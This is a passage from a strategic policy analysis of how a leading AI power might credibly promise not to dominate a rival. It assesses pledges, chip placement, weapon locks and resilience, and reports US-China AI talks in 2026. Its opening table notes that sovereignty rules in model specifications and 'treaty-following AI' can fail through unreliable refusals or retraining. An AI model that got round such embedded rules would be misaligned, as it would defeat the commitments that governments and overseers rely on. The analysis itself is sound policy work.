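| Pledges and diplomacy | Whether today's intentions will last | Treaties, summits and public statements | Hardly, because an aggressive leader can copy them |
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications, and treaty-following AI | That every capable system obeys, and that nobody has retrained one | Written specifications, with unreliable refusals | Not until refusals are reliable |
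| A stronger role for Congress in war | That Congress would know in time and object | A law with wide gaps | Slightly, if Congress opposed the president |
| Chips held abroad | How many there are, and whether the host could and would seize them | American data centres abroad, but no such host | Yes, if losing them would outweigh the gain from dominance |
| Hardware limits on chips | That no unrestricted chips are in use | Designs that need years of work | Yes, but only for the capabilities they block |
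| Active shields | The locks, the rest of the arsenal and the triggers | Launch locks that the owner controls | Yes, if most of the arsenal has them |
| Automatic degradation | That the trigger works and the leader has no replacements ready | A legal precedent in UN sanctions | Yes, if the damage would outweigh the gain |

None of the measures that could clearly raise the worst-case chance of a leader keeping its promise is ready for a laggard to rely on. Holding chips abroad is the closest to ready, because this depends more on a willing host and a treaty than on new technology.

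American presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first, as in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and be over in a day. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert action to a small group of congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight. Patell and Guest suggest closing such gaps and giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes, but they warn that new rules for AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

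Patell and Guest argue that several measures together may succeed where each would fail alone. For a cautious laggard, whether they do depends on how the measures could fail. An aggressive leader waiting for its chance could make a pledge, appoint a moderate defence secretary and put a sovereignty rule in a model specification, so more measures of this kind would do little to raise the laggard's lowest estimate of the chance that the leader keeps its promise. Chips abroad, independent legislators and locks on weapons would help more, because a leader would have to defeat each of them separately.

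### When modest measures are enough

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about these measures when the rival is unsure of the threat. Such a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it for trampling. They think that merely increasing the rival's confidence might keep it from starting a war. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the measures need only last until it catches up.

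This is clearly right for a rival that uses best estimates. If it puts each of the three chances at 50 per cent, the chance of being trampled is 12.5 per cent, below the example's limit of 20 per cent. But a rival with the same best estimates that acts on its worst case would attack if it couldn't rule out 70 per cent for each, because its worst case would be 34 per cent. A measure that convinced it that the chance of American aggression was at most 40 per cent would reduce the worst case to just under 20 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack.

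So a modest measure can also work on a maxmin reasoner, if the reasoner is confident that the other two chances are limited. If it thought the American advantage might be certain, the measure would have to lower its highest estimate of the chance of aggression to 20 per cent. Doubt about whether the danger is real reassures a government only if it averages its estimates rather than acting on the worst of them.

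### Resilience as reassurance

RAND's 2026 proposals focus more on surviving a broken promise than on making the promise believable. Following the Cold War model of guaranteed retaliation, Mazarr wants the United States to keep many ways of striking back, so that no one could hope to get away with an attack based on superintelligence. He also wants the two rivals to cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

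Frelinger and Mueller add that the United States should develop ways to counter its adversaries' military uses of AI as those uses change. Their "Rideout" approach is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

In the earlier formula, this kind of protection raises e for the country that has it. A laggard with secure communications, a protected power grid and forces that could survive a first strike would lose less from a broken promise. Such protection, unlike a promise, does not depend on the leader's goodwill. In the worked case, raising e from 5 to 15 was enough to make the laggard settle.

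But both RAND proposals aim to protect the United States. If the leader becomes more resilient and the laggard doesn't, the laggard's threat to retaliate deters less. A leader seeking a decisive strategic advantage would likewise have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. A resilience programme would therefore reassure a laggard only if the laggard could carry out one of its own and the leader avoided measures, such as extensive missile defences, that would cancel the laggard's deterrent.

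### Whether restraint concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with a country of similar strength would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. This is their reply to American officials who might object to the country tying its own hands to comfort an adversary. In their view, the United States would give up only the ability to trample others. They point out that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

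The reply will convince only a leader that doesn't want dominance very much. In the earlier example, an aggressive leader that stayed unbound would gain 60 if the laggard held back and lose 20 if the laggard attacked. Such a leader would accept real limits only if it thought the chance of war was above 75 per cent. A restrained leader would accept them to avoid even a small chance of war, as long as they had no other drawbacks for it.

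Such commitments would have other drawbacks. Rules wide enough to stop AI from contributing to new weapons would slow science, and a shield that was fooled could leave the country undefended. If a rival gained the advantage first, the United States would have bound only itself. Patell and Guest leave the design of mutual commitments to later research. They also acknowledge that once the United States could bind itself, adversaries might press it for promises that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

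The current American government talks mostly about winning the AI race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead."

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about binding the leader. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

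On 25 September the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent later said the two sides also expected to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release.

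These steps address accidents and misunderstandings. A warning channel could prevent a war if one country mistook a malfunctioning AI system for an attack by the other. Comparing testing methods is the closest the dialogue comes to verification, though it doesn't let either side test the other's models.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how to monitor compliance. Even with inspectors, the agreement would do little to reassure a laggard that fears subordination, because a leader could subdue the laggard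 while people gave every order.

A remark by Trump in Shenzhen illustrates the type shift problem. He told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections.

The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. They hold these talks under the trade consultations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.
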